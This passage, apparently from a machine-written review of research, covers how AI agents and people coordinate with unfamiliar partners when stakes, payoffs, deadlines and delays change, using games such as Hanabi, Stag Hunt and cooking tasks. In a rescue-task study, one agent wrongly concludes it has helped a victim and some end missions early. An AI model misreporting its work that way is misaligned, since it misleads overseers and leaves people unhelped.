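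NestRL trains agents in stages. A first group learns to adapt to fixed partners, mostly by waiting to see what they do. A second agent then trains with that group and learns to take the lead. This second agent succeeded in 82% of attempts with adaptive partners, compared with 63% for the same kind of agent without the staged training. When partners could cook only some of the recipes, it learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the partner's reaction before committing. In a study with 25 people, it delivered dishes in 80% of episodes, compared with 52% for the strongest existing method.

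These agents were trained on games and practised the same task for a long time, so their success doesn't support the case for pretraining. It does suggest testing coding agents' programs by pairing them with partners who wait and checking whether anyone starts cooking.

### Hanabi and conventions people wrote down

Chirra and colleagues ran each agent in Hanabi twice, once with only the rules and once with a description of the beginner level of H-group, the human conventions that the Will-Hanabi bot follows. The table's first row gives the highest score in each column among the game-trained methods they tested.

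| Agent | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with published convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best game-trained result | 24.43 | 19.70 | 5.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
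| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The description made a large difference with the Will-Hanabi bot, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, but little difference with the more tolerant bots trained on human games. An agent that can act on a written convention would be useful in emergencies, because hospitals, airports and fire services already have written procedures for them. Game-trained methods cannot directly use such documents.

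The programs were weaker than game-trained agents at ordinary Hanabi, perhaps because it is hard to write explicit rules for everything a long series of hints implies. The hybrids make up for this. To build them, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network through self-play and penalised it for departing from the moves the coding agent's program would have made. The network learned the program's conventions and became more accurate through billions of steps of practice.

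Language models that choose each Hanabi move directly have done less well. Hayler and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), in which different models played together. Stronger models scored higher, but the best agents averaged only about 15 points, even though software worked out the logical consequences of hints for them and they kept their points after a mistake that would normally reduce the score to zero.

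In Hayler and colleagues' own small version of Hanabi, with three colours and three ranks, one common failure occurred when the player receiving a hint applied a convention from the H-group documents that the player giving it had not followed. The receiver assumed that every card the hint pointed to should eventually be played. A convention that only one player follows can be worse than none, because a player with no conventions would have taken the hint literally.

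### What the agents already knew

Chirra and colleagues checked whether the coding agents had memorised the tests. They asked the models to name the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, draw them and explain how to coordinate in each. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the kitchens, and it scored zero on both the drawings and the strategies. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six but drew none of them exactly. Since GPT-6 Astra's programs did about as well as Claude Fable 5.1's, memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

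The researchers also designed two new kitchens, which had no published solutions for the models to learn. In Block Grid, the scores of ordinary self-play agents fell from 90 with their own partners to 31 with agents from other runs. The scores of GPT-6 Astra's programs fell from 74 to 66, and those of Claude Fable 5.1's programs fell from 76 to 64. In Pipeline Cook, self-play agents' scores fell from 80 to 36, while those of the two models' programs fell by no more than 5 points.

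However, an agent had a fresh session to write a program for each new kitchen. The result shows that the ability to write a suitable program carries over to unfamiliar kitchens, but it does not show whether a finished program would work in a kitchen it wasn't written for. In the hospital, the ability to write new programs would be useful if the managers knew the day before which fire doors would close. If the doors closed without warning, the robots would need existing programs that still worked.

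The Hanabi results are harder to interpret. Without any description of the H-group conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, almost three times as much as any game-trained method. This could reflect skill with an unfamiliar partner, but Fable may have recognised a familiar partner, since it also earned 86% of the marks in a quiz about those conventions. It scored 69% on worked examples, so knowing the rules did not guarantee that it could apply them well.

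Shared training text could also help models coordinate in a way that a quiz would not detect. Models trained on the same programming guides and discussions of teamwork may tend to divide the work in a kitchen the same way, even if they have never encountered that kitchen. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may have helped, and point out that people also rely on it when they coordinate with strangers.

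Shared training text can't be the whole explanation, though. The models in Hayler and colleagues' study shared much of their training text and still chose opposite meanings for the light. Claude Fable 5.1's programs also didn't need a partner from the same family, since they scored almost as well with the bots trained on human games (19.34) as with one another (19.50). The evidence against memorised solutions and family habits is therefore fairly strong, but a common background in human writing remains a plausible part of the explanation. That background might help with people and other language models but be of little use with a borrowed robot that learned entirely in a simulator.

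### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most obviously in their models. Most of Hayler and colleagues' results come from models of GPT-5.2's generation, while Chirra and colleagues' best results come from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The newer models account for much of the improvement. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its programs in a single attempt, as in the earlier study, they still beat the best game-trained method when playing with strangers in nine of ten games or game versions, all except Hanabi.

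Chirra and colleagues also compared single attempts with revised programs for three models in those ten settings. Revision improved the score with strangers in 25 of the 30 cases. Access to the coding tools without feedback from trial games did not consistently help.

The instructions may also have mattered. Chirra and colleagues told the agents not to assume that partners shared their roles or signals, and to avoid conventions that work only with copies of themselves. This is close to the written principle that fixed Cat and Dog. Results were weaker under the self-play instructions, which suggests that such wording has an effect, so an agent that hasn't been warned about strangers may be less careful.

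GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies, and its results depended heavily on the set-up. In Cat and Dog, it removed the wall in only 11% of games even at high effort. In the simple grounded kitchen, where pressing the recipe button serves the same purpose, its single-attempt programs averaged 130 points when paired with one another, about the same as after revision. The safe choice may have been more attractive in the kitchen, where pressing the button loses 5 points and a correct soup earns 20. Whatever the reason, the model's success in the kitchen was a poor guide to its behaviour in Cat and Dog, a simpler problem with the same structure.

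All the revised programs had time to prepare and a simulator of the situation, advantages that might be missing in an emergency. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

### Longer tasks and mixed teams

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested models that had to act without such preparation. Their environment, ALEM, is a survival game in which teams of three explore, gather materials, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to start the work and another to finish it within a short time. The number of agents needed for each rock or building can change between episodes, so a team can't rely on a fixed pattern. The agents read a text description of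 their surroundings and can send messages and keep notes.

Thirteen models, each in a team with copies of itself, averaged about 6% of the attainable reward. Even a team of three of the researchers reached just 22% at the hardest level, though they completed only 455 of the 10,000 possible steps in two hours. The models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and none were Claude models.

The results of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, support the case for pretraining. At the hardest level, it earned 17.5% of the reward available for coordination, while game-trained agents needed a billion steps of practice to reach 17.6%. GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks such as gathering and crafting, the second-best result, but only 4.2% of the coordination reward. Its individual performance would have been a misleading guide to how well its team worked together.

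Tessera and colleagues also checked how much of the performance came from familiarity with Craftax, the game ALEM builds on. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the full rules of Craftax, and 8.8% when also given ALEM's coordination rules and cues during play. Knowing Craftax therefore barely helped the model coordinate. A crisis may not provide such cues, since a blocked corridor has no label giving the number of robots needed to clear it.

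The agents relied heavily on communication to coordinate. Without messages, Gemini's share of the coordination reward dropped from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their performance on ordinary tasks changed much less. The agents used messages mainly to settle what to do, who would do it and when. They had little ability to coordinate silently, even though every member of a team was a copy of the same model.

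In early evidence from six mixed-model teams, every team earned less coordination reward than its three models had averaged in single-model teams. The average shortfall was 3.3 percentage points. Most of the mixed teams did slightly better at ordinary tasks. Comparing them with an average is a little unfair, because a task that needs all three agents may depend on the weakest one, but this can't explain every case. When Gemini 3.1 Pro joined two Gemma models as the team's warrior, the team earned 5.0%, less than the 8.8% earned by three copies of the weaker Gemma. Rotating the roles raised the mixed team's score to 8.6%, so part of the loss came from how the roles were assigned.

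### When the plan changes midway

Agents in an emergency may also have to abandon a plan they have already divided among themselves. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents repairing a water network when an authorised order comes to deliver bottled water instead. Both carry on with the obsolete repair, one despite acknowledging the order and the other because it has lost its connection and has no way of knowing about it.

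Kim and colleagues built a simulation that separately records when the objective changes, when each agent receives the news, when it changes its own plan and what it does next. A log of only acknowledgements and completed tasks would show no problem as long as both agents eventually met the new objective, such as delivering water. The simulation also includes forged orders, and restrictions that remain in force after the objective changes. For example, a team that switches to delivering water must still stay off a protected route.

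In tests with small language models, a common-sense rule of passing on any waiting notice before returning to one's own work appeared to help. The team whose model had this rule built in finished on time in all four test settings, while the team whose model had other forms of help did so in only one. If chance alone had decided which of these eight episodes succeeded, a result this favourable to the rule would have occurred about one time in 14. Each team also had only one language model, working with two scripted partners.

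The researchers added the rule after watching an earlier run go wrong. Such a rule makes sense in a real system, but a team that needs it has not shown that it can decide for itself whom to tell when the plan changes.

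## Changing the stakes and the payoffs

An emergency can raise the stakes in several ways, which affect coordination differently. Suppose the hospital's robots normally carry laundry. If they carry blood instead, a prompt delivery and a late one may both matter ten times as much, so every payoff grows in proportion. In an evacuation, a smooth pass in the corridor may be worth no more than usual, while a collision blocks the only way out, so only the loss from a mismatch grows. And if the managers score each robot only on how many patients from its own ward get out, the robots' interests begin to conflict.

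### When only the loss grows

In the original Cat and Dog, Alice should use the light only if the probability q that Bob shares her convention is above 0.75. Now let a wrong guess cost L instead of 10. If Bob always guesses, the light is worth

10q − L(1 − q) = (L + 10)q − L,

and removing the wall is still worth 5. The light is the better choice only when

q > (L + 5)/(L + 10).

| Loss from a wrong guess | Confidence needed to use the light | Average return from the light if q = 0.9 | Unbroken run of successes needed as evidence |
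|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.955 | −1 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | −91 | 604 |

When the penalty for a wrong guess is 10, a convention that works nine times in ten earns more than removing the wall. If the penalty rises to 100, the same convention loses 1 on average, and Alice should remove the wall instead. Bob has not changed, so a test with new partners would not reveal the problem.

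The last column gives the number of successes in a row that would be strong evidence that q is high enough. If q were exactly at the threshold, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. Eleven straight successes are enough for ordinary stakes, but Alice would need 604 before risking a loss of 1,000. Even that many would be evidence about the crisis only if Bob behaves in it as he did on ordinary days.

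A large loss can also undermine the fallback. Suppose Bob misnames an animal he can see with probability e. Removing the wall is then worth 5 − (L + 10)e, while bailing is worth 1. When the loss L from a wrong guess is 10, removing the wall is better unless Bob is wrong more than 20% of the time. When L is 1,000, an error rate of 0.4% is enough to make bailing better.

Many game-trained agents could not respond to a larger loss, because they usually do not observe the payoffs. An Alice trained with a loss of 10 would keep using the light when the loss was 1,000. The Gigaflow driving policy is an exception, since it receives its own priorities as an input.

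Language models can read the new payoffs but may not act on them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends up below 120, all the players lose whatever they have kept with probability p. If they contribute equal shares of the 120, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the group should aim for the target only when p is above 0.5.

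Groups of six copies of each model played at 11 levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and the money could not help anybody. In separate calls, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more and changed their answer as the risk changed, but in the game they still paid about the same amount. An operator with records only from high-risk games would see sensible teamwork and could not tell that the models would do the same at a risk of 10%.

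This habit errs on the side of caution. In Cat and Dog it could err towards risk instead, because Hayler and colleagues found models strongly averse to paying for the wall. Running that game with losses of 10, 100 and 1,000 for a mistake would show whether a model becomes more willing to pay as the loss grows.

People respond to more than the threshold. Much of the evidence comes from the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag is worth more but takes both hunters to catch, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by choosing what they expect the other to choose so, like Alice, they have to decide how far to rely on the other.

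In 2001, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three Stag Hunts. In all three, stag was the better choice only if the other player would choose it with a probability above 0.8. People settled on hare more often when the wrong choice cost more. But in the version where mistakes cost the most, hare's payoff also varied little, paying 35 or 40 depending on the other player's choice, compared with 42 or 12 in the version where mistakes cost the least.

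*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separated these two explanations. Changing how risky one action was relative to the other sharply affected people's choices, while increasing the loss from mistakes with relative riskiness held constant had no effect. In Cat and Dog, a larger loss makes the light riskier relative to the wall, so people would probably shift towards the wall, which is the recommended choice under the threshold.

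### When every payoff grows

If every payoff in Cat and Dog is k times as large, Alice compares 10kq − 10k(1 − q) with 5k. The k cancels, so the threshold for q stays at 0.75. In theory, a convention that is good enough when the stakes are low is also good enough when they are high, provided that the benefits have grown as much as the losses.

This assumes Alice is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average payoff. Suppose instead that she values a payoff of x at −exp(−0.01x), a standard way to represent mild risk aversion. She then needs a confidence of about 0.77 at the original payoffs and about 0.90 when all payoffs are ten times as large.

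*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that attitudes to risk can determine which outcome a population learns. In some games where the safer and better-paid outcomes differ, sufficiently risk-averse agents settle on the safer one in the long run, while sufficiently risk-seeking agents settle on the better-paid one.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) compares agents with different levels of risk aversion in a Stag Hunt. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 as a team, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. When the researchers added random disturbances to the partner's behaviour, the hare hunters kept most of their earnings and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. Scores from ordinary play would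 favour the stag hunters, just as they would favour the timid and habitual Alices when paired with their usual Bob.

Laboratories cannot pay people enough to recreate the stakes of an emergency. Participants in Cooper and Van Huyck's *Coordination and Transfer* (2017) earned an average of $28.54 for 60 to 90 minutes. In one session, a mistake made the Stag Hunt payoffs ten times too large for two groups of eight, with no obvious effect on their choices. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since it comes from only 16 people. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that earlier research usually found modest effects of stakes on people, and that these effects depended on the task and on how large the stakes were relative to income.

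An emergency can also cause losses unlike any payment, such as the death of someone who had no part in the decision. Laboratory games are therefore better evidence about how the pattern of payoffs affects people than about how fear or responsibility does.

Han and colleagues tested proportional growth directly in language models, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In any round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs of copies played 10,000 games of ten rounds, with penalties multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling only changes the units, so theory predicts no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the ten factors, while Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%.

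The largest departures came when penalties were fractions of a point. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Raising penalties from ordinary to very large had no consistent effect across models. The results are therefore weak evidence that high stakes themselves change how models behave, and stronger evidence that behaviour depends on the numbers in the prompt. An operator who describes the same costs in millions of dollars instead of thousands may change the agent's behaviour.

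*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that models were less sensitive to the units of the payoffs. The models learned how similar their partner was to them before deciding whether to cooperate, and multiplying all the payoffs had no qualitative effect. Raising only the benefit that cooperation brought to the other player made them willing to cooperate with less similar partners, which is a reasonable response. The two papers used different tasks, but the players' interests partly conflict in both, so neither paper shows how models would behave in a pure coordination problem.

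### Experience with other payoffs

Routine interactions may already include changing payoffs, and practice with these can carry over to new ones. In 2000, Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had people play a series of 75 Stag Hunts with changing payoffs. Cooper and Van Huyck later repeated the series with 12 groups of eight, in which each person played the others in turn. Two players who both chose stag earned 370 points each, while a player who chose stag alone earned nothing. Choosing hare paid a guaranteed amount between 1 and 369, which changed each time. To choose stag, a player needed a level of confidence that the other would too equal to that amount divided by 370, so it could range from almost 0 to almost 1.

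The researchers also added a varying constant to all the payoffs and switched the labels at random, which made it useless to keep pressing the same button. By the last 15 rounds, eight of the 12 groups were choosing stag at least 80% of the time, and none had settled on hare. Four groups chose stag every time, even in the eight rounds in which hare would have paid more on average against a partner who was equally likely to choose either. Their history supported the rule "choose stag whatever hare pays", because they had seen it work at many different payoffs. If hare had always paid 50, they would have learned little from the same success about what a partner would choose when hare paid 350.

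Cooper and Van Huyck had bet $5 on whether such experience would carry over to a larger team. They tested this with a minimum game, in which each of eight players chooses a number and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest one. High numbers pay best if everyone chooses them, but one cautious player lowers the payoff for the rest. Two groups that had learned to hunt stag soon fell back to the safe choice. If each of the other seven players is 80% likely to choose a high number, the chance that all seven do is only about 21% (0.8⁷).

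They then designed a more forgiving test, with 352 participants across all its conditions. Eight players each choose a number from 1 to 7. Beforehand, the researchers announce a position among the other seven players' choices, such as the lowest or the third lowest, and each player does best by matching the number in that position. If everyone chooses 7, each earns 260 points, compared with 140 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when the number to match turns out to be 1 loses 220 points.

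Groups with Stag Hunt experience chose higher numbers than groups without it. In the early rounds, the difference was about as large as the effect of moving the target position up by one, such as from lowest to second lowest. Most of the difference came from the strict versions, where the target was near the lowest choice. Groups that had hunted stag more often also chose higher numbers. People's choices in the first Stag Hunt did not predict their later numbers, so people had probably learned to be ambitious during the session.

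Experience could also mislead people, since varied practice helps only if its lessons hold in the new case. In groups without Stag Hunt practice, the target position changed every round, and players gave lessons from a very different position about as much weight as lessons from a similar one. Their average choice fell from 4.22 to 4.12 between the first and last blocks of a 42-round session, while in groups whose target position never changed, it rose from 4.27 to 5.16.

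Devetag (2001) found stronger transfer to the minimum game itself in *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games*, an early version of an article published in 2005. Twelve groups of seven first played a "critical mass" game, in which choosing the number n earns n points if at least n players choose it, and nothing otherwise. A group can move up to higher numbers gradually, because only the highest requires everyone to choose it. Half of the groups played a version with a bonus for each additional player.

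In seven of the 12 groups, all members chose 7. Six of those seven did so again in the minimum game, compared with one of the other five. None of the 11 groups that began with the minimum game did so, and ten of them ended with a lowest choice of 1. However, only one of the successful groups carried its precedent over in the first round. The others needed more rounds of the new game, and many emergencies allow only one attempt.

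A temporary change in payoffs can also set a lasting precedent. In 2006, Brandts and Cooper started groups on a minimum game with little reward for high effort, and most settled on low effort. Effort rose when the researchers increased the reward, though large increases worked no better than small ones. When the original payoffs returned, effort did not collapse. Two teams that face the same payoffs today may therefore behave differently because one was once rewarded more for high effort.

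In most of these experiments, the same people stayed together and knew that the others had shared their experience. Cooper and Van Huyck ask whether their result would hold if the groups changed. Weber found in 2006 that small groups could keep coordinating well as they grew when the newcomers knew the group's history, which partly answers the question. The hospital could give borrowed robots its records, but only some kinds of robot could use them.

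### When interests conflict

Better knowledge of a partner's convention does not help if the partner no longer wants to follow it. Suppose Bob alone receives a bonus of 25 for saying "dog". If the animal is a cat, saying "cat" earns him 10 and saying "dog" earns him −10 + 25 = 15, so he will say "dog" even if he understands the light perfectly. Removing the wall does not help either, because that fallback works only if Bob wants to give the right answer. So Alice should bail when she sees a cat.

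In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) made a similar change halfway through an experiment. They put 140 students into 14 groups of ten and paired them randomly and anonymously in every round. Each player earned 20 if both chose X and 10 if both chose Y. If they chose differently, the one who chose X earned nothing and the other earned an amount T.

When T is 10 or 15, the game is a Stag Hunt, and X is the better choice if the partner will choose it with a probability above 0.5 or 0.67, respectively. When T is 25 or 30, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Y then earns more in that round whatever the partner does, so the only reason to choose X is its effect on later rounds. After each round there was a five-in-six chance of another, which in theory was enough for a group to sustain cooperation.

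The researchers changed T twice, after roughly 30 rounds each time. The table gives the share of choices that were X.

| Value of T, in order | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 15, 25, 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| 30, 10, 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 25, 15, 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |

In the groups that began with T at 10, almost perfect cooperation broke down when one payoff changed and returned when it changed back. The people and the available actions stayed the same throughout. A record of only the first and third stages would therefore show almost perfect cooperation and miss the breakdown. Players also expected others to react to the change. They predicted at the start that 88% of the others would choose X, but this fell to 49% when T rose to 30.

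No group carried efficient play from the Stag Hunt into the Prisoner's Dilemma. Inefficient play did carry over in two of the 14 groups, both of which had the smaller change in T. One of these groups had learned to choose Y in the Prisoner's Dilemma and kept doing so in the Stag Hunt, although everybody would have earned more from X.

In an earlier study, published in 2000, Knez and Camerer found that small groups with a history of efficient play in a minimum game cooperated more than usual in a later Prisoner's Dilemma, but only when the actions had the same numbers in both games. Those players may have carried over a familiar action more than a general willingness to cooperate. By contrast, Cooper and Van Huyck's participants, who had practised with changing payoffs and labels, did not need this similarity between games.

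The successes and failures seem to differ mainly in whether a player who expected the others to cooperate would still want to do so. In the minimum game the player would, so a good precedent can help by making people more confident in one another, though a large team may need more confidence than the precedent provides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is confident that the other will cooperate is still tempted to defect. In the hospital, practice in other corridors might help robots that all try to get every patient out, but it is unlikely to help much if each robot earns credit only for its own ward.

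In milder conflicts, the parties disagree about which agreement to reach but all prefer any agreement to none. In 1998, Knez studied people who moved from a two-person to a three-person game of this kind. Those who had settled on equal payoffs as a pair were more likely to choose the action that supported equal payoffs among three. They were also more likely to choose the action that supported a rival outcome favouring a coalition, so their experience did not point clearly to one agreement.

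*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in another such game, the Bargaining Table. Two players sit at different positions on a board with several disks, and each privately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. A disk's position can serve as a focal point, since the nearer player has an obvious claim to it.

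The researchers paired OpenAI's open models with recorded human choices. With the basic instructions, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its partners received only 18.8. A company that tracked only its own agent's score would not notice that partners did worse with the smaller model.

A conflict of interest may also stay hidden until the last moment. In the disaster game of Huynh and colleagues, a player who pays less than the others always keeps more, unless the group loses everything. When the researchers mixed different models in one group, a single partner that stopped paying in the last round often made the group miss its target if the other players had paid exactly their share. Groups that had been paying more than necessary could absorb the shortfall. In ordinary games without such a partner, the groups that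 paid exactly their share would have earned more, because they wasted nothing.

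## Adding time pressure, delay and overload

Alice has more reason to check what Bob will understand when a mismatch would cause a larger loss, but less reason when time is short, because checking uses some of the little time she has. Emergencies often combine large potential losses with little time.

### When checking costs more

Suppose that removing the wall in Cat and Dog costs c instead of 5, because it takes time that the pair needs for something else. Checking is then worth 10 − c. The light is still worth 20q − 10 if Bob always guesses, where q is the probability that he shares Alice's convention. The light is better than checking when

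20q − 10 > 10 − c, or q > (20 − c)/20.

| Cost of checking | Value of checking | Best alternative to the light | Confidence needed to use the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Checking | 0.75 |
| 7 | 3 | Checking | 0.65 |
| 9 | 1 | Checking or bailing | 0.55 |
| 12 | −2 | Bailing | 0.55 |

Once the penalty for checking reaches 9, checking is no better than bailing, and the threshold stops falling because Alice can always bail. In a burning building, bailing may not be a safe option, since doing nothing could be as bad as guessing wrong. If bailing and checking both left the pair with −10, the light would be the best choice however little Alice knew about Bob.

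Time pressure therefore makes it sensible to rely on a convention even when an agent knows its partner no better than before. If Alice puts q at 0.6 and checking reduces the payoff by 5, she removes the wall every time and never has a failure. If checking reduces the payoff by 9, the light has an expected payoff of 2 and checking has a payoff of 1, so she uses the light, and the pair loses 10 in four games out of ten. Alice makes the best choice in both cases, so even a careful agent with a perfect record in unhurried conditions can fail 40% of the time under pressure.

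If a wrong guess also loses 100 instead of 10, the threshold is about 0.92 when checking reduces the payoff by 9. The larger loss outweighs the time pressure, so Alice should use the light only if she is very sure of Bob.

Time pressure can also make checking unreliable. Suppose removing the wall still costs 5, but with probability d it comes down too late for Bob to answer. Checking is then worth 10(1 − d) − 5. If the chance of being late is 40%, checking is worth 1, the same as when removing the wall cost 9.

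A fallback that works well for one pair at a time can fail under overload. In the hospital's invented drills, 98% of routine meetings succeeded, compared with 62% when both the partners and the situation were new. At 60 meetings an hour, that means about one stuck pair an hour on a normal day and 23 in the evacuation. A porter who needs five minutes for each pair can clear 12 an hour, so the queue grows by 11 every hour. More cautious robots would add to the queue, with 60 calls an hour if every pair stopped and called the porter. No test of a single pair would reveal this problem. Robotaxis have had it in practice, when their requests for human help piled up during a power cut.

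### Deadlines

Language models also have difficulty with time because they receive a conversation as text, which doesn't show how many seconds have passed unless somebody adds a clock.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on salary, start date and other terms. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. Some agents learned the time limit only at the start, while others also saw the seconds left at each turn.

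A chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when the limit was stated only at the start, and in 97 when the agents could see the countdown. The offers were about equally good, but agents that could see the countdown were much more willing to accept them.

When the researchers replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 4% under the clock. The partner, task and payoffs were the same, so anyone who judged the pair by its turn-limited record would have expected almost perfect results under the clock too.

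Counting turns does make the problem easier, because the agents don't have to estimate the time and long messages don't use up more of the limit. Under a time limit, the average negotiation ran to 627 words, which take more than four minutes to say. Shorter messages would have left more time for offers, yet the agents who saw the countdown shortened theirs by only 6%. The simulated speech doesn't explain the benefit of the countdown, because the countdown also helped when speech wasn't simulated, raising the share of deals from 1% to 84% with a limit of 30 seconds.

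Sehgal and colleagues later told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Limit stated at the start | Shown the time left | Told to track the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 chat | 1.7 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.3 | 35.3 | 14.3 |

The instruction helped GPT-5.1 chat more than an actual countdown did, and it slightly hurt GPT-5 mini. Repeatedly telling GPT-5.1 chat that the deadline was approaching and that it should act urgently also worked better than the countdown, even though this gave it no information about the time. The model could evidently negotiate quickly but often didn't unless prompted.

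Reasoning also takes time. The small open model Qwen3-8B reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) before each message, ran out of time after a few turns, and reached a deal in at most 3%.

In Hayler and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 usually removed the wall at high reasoning effort and never at low effort. An operator who lowers the effort to help an agent meet its deadline may therefore also remove its caution with strangers. Nobody would notice this in routine work with familiar partners, where low effort gives the same result sooner.

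These negotiations are imperfect evidence about coordination, because the two sides' interests partly conflicted and some of the delay may have been hard bargaining. The models are also no longer the strongest available, and there was no comparison with people.

### Urgency as a word in the prompt

Silva and Macharet (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, tested language models on a more obviously urgent task. Agents moved between rooms and delivered water, food or medicine to victims, some of whom the prompt labelled urgent. The agents knew the whole map and every victim's needs, and they messaged one another at every step. A run could last up to 60 steps, but there was no clock, and urgent victims did not get worse while they waited.

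The models did act on the label, as all eight reached urgent victims in fewer steps than a program that followed fixed rules and used urgency only to break ties. But they rescued fewer people. The program saved 34 of the 35 victims, while the best model averaged 28.5 and the worst 20. Some agents ended the mission early, and one wrongly concluded that it had helped a victim. In one successful run, two or more agents were in the same room seven times, compared with once for the program.

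These models were small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and current ones would probably do better. But the program also did so well partly because it always worked with copies of itself. Under its rules, an agent ignores a victim whom a closer agent is equipped to help. This avoids a lot of duplicated effort as long as the closer agent follows the same rules. If the closer agent is a borrowed robot with other priorities, each may leave the victim to the other.

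### When silence carries information

Partners who cannot talk may still learn from how long the other waits. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) studied this in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, using a simplified two-player version of the card game The Mind. Each player holds cards numbered between 1 and 100, and together they must play all of them in ascending order without taking turns or communicating. A player with a 12 should therefore play sooner than one with an 80. The longer a player sees their partner wait, the less likely the partner is to hold a low card.

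The researchers paired each player with programs that followed known rules. One kind of program waited in proportion to the gap between the last card on the table and its own next card. Another used the partner's silence to estimate who held the lower card, and played once it was 85% confident. Each kind had a version that also adjusted to the partner's tempo. A fifth program played at random. The players were 150 people, three AI agents and ten language models. The AI agents operated the same on-screen game as the people, in real time. The language models received the game state as text and chose at each simulated time step whether to wait or play.

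The best text models matched or beat people on accuracy and speed, although their speed was measured in simulated time. The agents that used a real screen and a real clock could be as accurate as people, but they took much longer. An operator who relied on the text results would greatly overestimate how fast the same model is in real time.

People also improved more than the models as they got to know their partner. With the proportional program that adjusted its tempo, people's error rate fell from 18.8% in the first third of their cards to 12.6% in the last third, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 9.5% to 9.4%. With the program that drew conclusions from silence, people's error rate fell from 14.6% to 10.7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 10.0% to 7.2%. Yang and colleagues see little adaptation by the model in these figures. The results with the second program do not support that very well, because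 both error rates fell by a little over a quarter and the model played only a third as many games as people did. GPT-6 Astra also started with fewer errors than people had at the end, so it had less room to improve. Stronger evidence for their view is that only people got more accurate with all five kinds of partner.

Several models also changed how long they waited when the researchers asked for a decision every quarter of a second instead of every second, as if they were counting the requests and not the seconds. Larger models were more consistent. In an emergency, an operator might well make an agent check its surroundings more often, which could unintentionally change how long it waits.

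A pair that coordinates through timing is vulnerable to any delay that only one partner knows about. Suppose that two players each wait half a second per number, the last card was 0, and they hold 30 and 40. The 30 should appear after 15 seconds and the 40 after 20. If a slow connection holds up the 30 by six seconds, the second player sees nothing for 20 seconds and mistakenly plays the 40, even though both players followed their shared convention exactly. Two hospital robots that have learned to treat a three-second pause as "you go first" could collide in the same way if an overloaded network delayed every message by three seconds.

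### When delay creates a temptation

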